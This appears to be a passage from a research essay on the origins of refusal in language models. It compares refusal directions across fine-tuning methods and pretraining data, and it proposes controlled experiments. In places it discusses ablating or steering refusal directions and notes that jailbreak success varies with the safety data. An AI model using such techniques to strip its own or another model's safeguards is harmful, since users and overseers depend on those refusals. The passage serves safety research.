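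Where the refusal begins may explain more. After training with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen began their responses with a marker that starts the reasoning, whether the prompt was harmful or harmless, and the decision whether to refuse came later. Researchers usually compute a refusal direction just before the response begins. At that point, these models are about to produce the same token for both kinds of prompt, so on Labunets's account there is no pull towards a refusal word. The direction could be quite different just because the decision has moved to a later token. Computing it again at the end of the reasoning would test this.

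The components that most affected refusal in Llama also differed by training method. After training on plain answers, the component with the largest effect was an attention head in layer 30, which suppressed refusal. (Attention heads move information between tokens.) After training with reasoning, it was the feed-forward block of layer 31, which promoted refusal. After preference training, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks. These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning only strengthens one existing mechanism.

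When the researchers replaced first-layer activations for a harmful prompt with those for a harmless one, refusal was affected. They also take this as a sign that the models learned concepts of harm in pretraining. But activations that early mostly encode which words are in the prompt, so replacing them changes the request itself, whether or not the model has yet represented it as harmful. The Qwen results need extra caution as well, because the researchers describe Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model, which suggests that the model they started from had already been through some fine-tuning.

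A useful control would be a fourth copy of each base model, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with no refusals. If the harmful-minus-harmless direction moved just as far in that copy, learning to refuse wouldn't be the reason it moved. If it stayed close to the base model's direction, refusal training would be responsible for the movement.

Another way to vary the fine-tuning is to change what a refusal contains. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In one version, the response to a harmful request began with a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explained why. In another, they kept only the explanation.

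| Model and training responses | Complied with harmful requests (AdvBench) | Complied with harmless requests that sound harmful (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statement and explanation | 2% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | 2% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B, statement and explanation | 1% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, explanation only | 4% | 75% |

A base model can therefore learn to turn down harmful requests without seeing a stock refusal in fine-tuning. The explanation-only models were also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that only sound harmful. Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals make a model more likely to rely on superficial wording.

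These models offer a good test of the gradient account. If the refusal direction mainly reflects a pull towards one opening word, models trained only on explanations should have a noticeably different direction, because their responses open in many ways. If the direction stayed the same, something the two kinds of training share, such as a representation of harm, would be a better explanation. A judge would need to read each whole response to identify refusals, since counting opening phrases would miss an explanation that doesn't include "I can't".

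Researchers can compare the influence of the base model and the fine-tuning data by varying both. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

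Refusal may not behave like these biases. Chang and colleagues found that which jailbreaks worked depended more on the safety data than on the pretraining run. Developers deliberately train models to refuse, but nobody writes instruction data to teach these biases, so fine-tuning may well matter more for refusal. Cross-tuning could test this directly by measuring refusal rates. Refusal directions are simpler to compare between models that share a base, because comparing them across bases requires a rotation.

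We can also infer little about whether a model still refuses from how far its refusal direction moves. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) took models that already refused harmful requests, trained them on a series of new tasks, and tried two ways of preserving their safety. Training on example refusals rotated the refusal direction more than training the model to match its original output probabilities, but it also reduced harmful answers more. After training on example refusals, their Llama model still largely refused when they ablated the direction they had extracted from it. A small rotation also needn't mean that the mechanism is unchanged.

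### Teaching a refusal that must be new

The most direct test of backward transfer uses a behaviour that the base model certainly never learned. For example, we could fine-tune a base model to decline all questions about birds and answer everything else. Ordinary text would not teach a model this rule, so it must come from fine-tuning. We would then take the direction that separates birds from other topics in the fine-tuned model and try it in the base model.

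The base model already represents birds, so its activations for bird questions will almost certainly separate from those for other questions along this direction. The separation that Arditi and colleagues found in base models would therefore appear even for a refusal rule that the model never learned in pretraining. A high cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned directions would be unsurprising for the same reason.

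The result of steering is harder to predict. If adding the bird direction makes the base model refuse unrelated questions, then a direction can transfer even when the rule behind it is new. In that case, the transfer of an ordinary refusal direction would not be evidence that pretraining taught the model when to refuse. It would show at most that the base model can refuse when steered.

The experiment could go as follows.

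1. Choose a base model with public pretraining data. Check that it declines questions about birds no more often than questions about fish or trees.
2. Make several copies and fine-tune each on the same ordinary instructions, after removing any refusals. Teach one copy to decline harmful requests, and teach each of the others to decline one harmless topic. Use the same refusal wordings and the same number of examples throughout.
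3. Make one more copy that learns no refusals. Its direction for birds shows how much of the bird-refusal direction is just the topic.
4. Compute each direction at the same layer and token position, with the same prompt format.
5. Add each direction to the base model at the same length while it answers neutral questions, and count refusals. Repeat with random vectors and with directions computed from shuffled labels.
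6. Ablate each direction from the base model while it responds to harmful requests that it sometimes refuses unaided.

Kim and Kim's fine-tuning used fewer than 1,300 examples, so making 20 or more copies of a small model should be practical. Using the same refusal wordings matters because Labunets's results suggest that varied openings alone would change the directions. The ordinary instructions also matter because fine-tuning on a narrow subject could leave recognizable traces in a model's activations that affect the comparison. Labunets cites work by Minder and colleagues that found such traces.

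Another copy should learn a new response as well as a new rule, for example by answering every bird question with "Ask the lamp." The base model can complete an ordinary refusal from its first words, but it is unlikely to follow "Ask" with "the lamp". If adding the direction makes the base model write "Ask" and then continue with "your doctor", the direction is only raising the probability of the first word. Refusal directions might work the same way in base models.

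The decision rule needs to be fixed in advance. For each direction, let

gain = refusal rate with the direction added − refusal rate with a random vector of the same length added

As in the ranking of refusal among 20 control directions, the harmful-request direction would have to come first. Its transfer would count as evidence about pretraining only if its gain were larger than those for all 20 harmless topics. Suppose adding it raises refusals by 76 percentage points more than the random vector does. If the new refusals have gains of between 55 and 81 points, 76 is an ordinary result for a rule that the base model never had. If they have gains of between 0 and 12 points, the base model responds to something specific in the harmful-request direction. (These figures are invented.)

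| Result in the base model | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Directions for new refusals work as well as the one for harmful requests | Successful steering is no evidence that the refusal rule came from pretraining |
| Only the direction for harmful requests causes refusals | The base model already connects harm with refusing |
| Ablating the bird direction stops the base model's own refusals of harmful requests | Fine-tuning built the new refusals on a way of refusing that the base model already had |
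| No direction has an effect, including the base model's own | The model is too hard to steer, or the layer is wrong |

The result in the third row would be the most interesting because birds have nothing to do with harm, so a shared representation of harmfulness couldn't explain it. It would be good evidence that part of the mechanism for refusing came from pretraining, even though fine-tuning supplied the rule. The ablation would again need matched controls.

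Labunets's chemistry experiment also taught a model to refuse requests about a harmless subject, but it started from a chat model and didn't test the resulting direction in the base model. Repeating it from the OLMo 2 1B base model and adding the backward-transfer test would cover most of the experiment proposed here.

### Changing the pretraining data

Removing refusals from the pretraining data tests whether the base model needed them to form the refusal direction. Researchers would train two base models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on data without refusals, then fine-tune both on the same safety examples. They wouldn't need a rotation to align the two runs, because they would compare each base model only with its own chat model.

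What to remove depends on where we think refusal comes from.

| Text removed | If the base model then stops refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Refusals written by chatbots | It had learned from the output of earlier chat models |
| All refusals of harmful requests, including those between people | It had learned from how people respond to such requests |
| All ways of declining, including admissions of ignorance | It had learned a general way of declining |
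| The same amount of other dialogue | The loss of dialogue matters, not the loss of refusals |

The last row is a control. The other rows are hard to interpret without it, since a model that has seen less dialogue may refuse less simply because it is worse at continuing a conversation.

The first measurement is how often each base model refuses. The second is whether each chat model's refusal direction still matches its base model's, relative to control directions. If removing refusals from the pretraining data changes neither the match nor the direction's causal effects, the match didn't depend on examples of refusal and more likely comes from a representation of harm or topic. The third measurement is how many safety examples each base model needs before it refuses, say, 90% of harmful requests. A model that already had the refusal mechanism should need fewer, but both models should learn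 an unrelated habit, such as a new answer layout, equally fast.

If a base model trained on the filtered data didn't refuse but the control model did, that would show that the removed text mattered. If the filtered model still refused, the result would be harder to interpret, because no filter catches everything. For example, if the data contained a million refusals and the filter removed 99% of them, 10,000 would remain, which might be enough to learn from.

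Changing only the end of pretraining takes much less compute than changing all of it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, trained on about 49 billion tokens, into six branches. They trained each branch on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a different source: general web text, web text filtered differently, discussions of norms and values, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. All six then received the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same preference training for helpfulness.

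After SFT, the branches were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Their refusal rates diverged during preference training, which wasn't aimed at safety and reduced refusals in all of them. The refusal rate, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch but only 24.0 in the safety branch. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task had a similar effect, lowering refusals by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch.

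The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety and web text, but in opposite orders.

| Prompts | Refusals lost, safety text last | Refusals lost, safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 points | 12.7 points |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 points | 44.2 points |
| XSTest (harmful prompts) | 34.8 points | 50.7 points |

So pretraining data can affect a model's refusals even when the refusal rate after SFT doesn't show it. Two chat models may refuse equally often even though pretraining contributed more to refusal in one than in the other. A refusal rate measured right after fine-tuning could therefore miss an effect of removing refusals from pretraining, so researchers should continue training both the filtered and unfiltered models and measure again.

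The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of them. The text about norms and values contained more explicit refusal language, but it didn't protect refusals consistently across the three sets of prompts. Text about harm helped more than the language of refusing, which fits the repurposing reading somewhat better than the learned-refusal reading. But the safety text also looked much more like the later safety examples, so the benefit may come from having a little fine-tuning data in pretraining, as with Qwen's pretraining data, rather than from a concept that a model would pick up from ordinary text.

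The safety branch also refused more harmless requests than the web branch, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' responses were. The surviving effect was therefore a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about which requests to refuse. The effect shrank as the added text became a smaller part of pretraining. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens, the safety branch's advantage fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with wide variation between seeds. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5. A small amount of safety text at the end of full-length pretraining may therefore make little difference, but these results don't show the effect of refusals spread throughout the pretraining data.

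The six branches would also suit a study of refusal directions. They share nearly all of their pretraining, so their coordinates should still agree closely, which researchers can check with control directions. They could then compute the harmful-minus-harmless direction in each branch before and after SFT to see whether safety text had already moved the base direction towards the one that later controls refusal. If safety text had moved it, but the base direction in the branch with more refusal language had not moved that way, fine-tuning would more likely be building on a representation of harm than on a learned habit of refusing.
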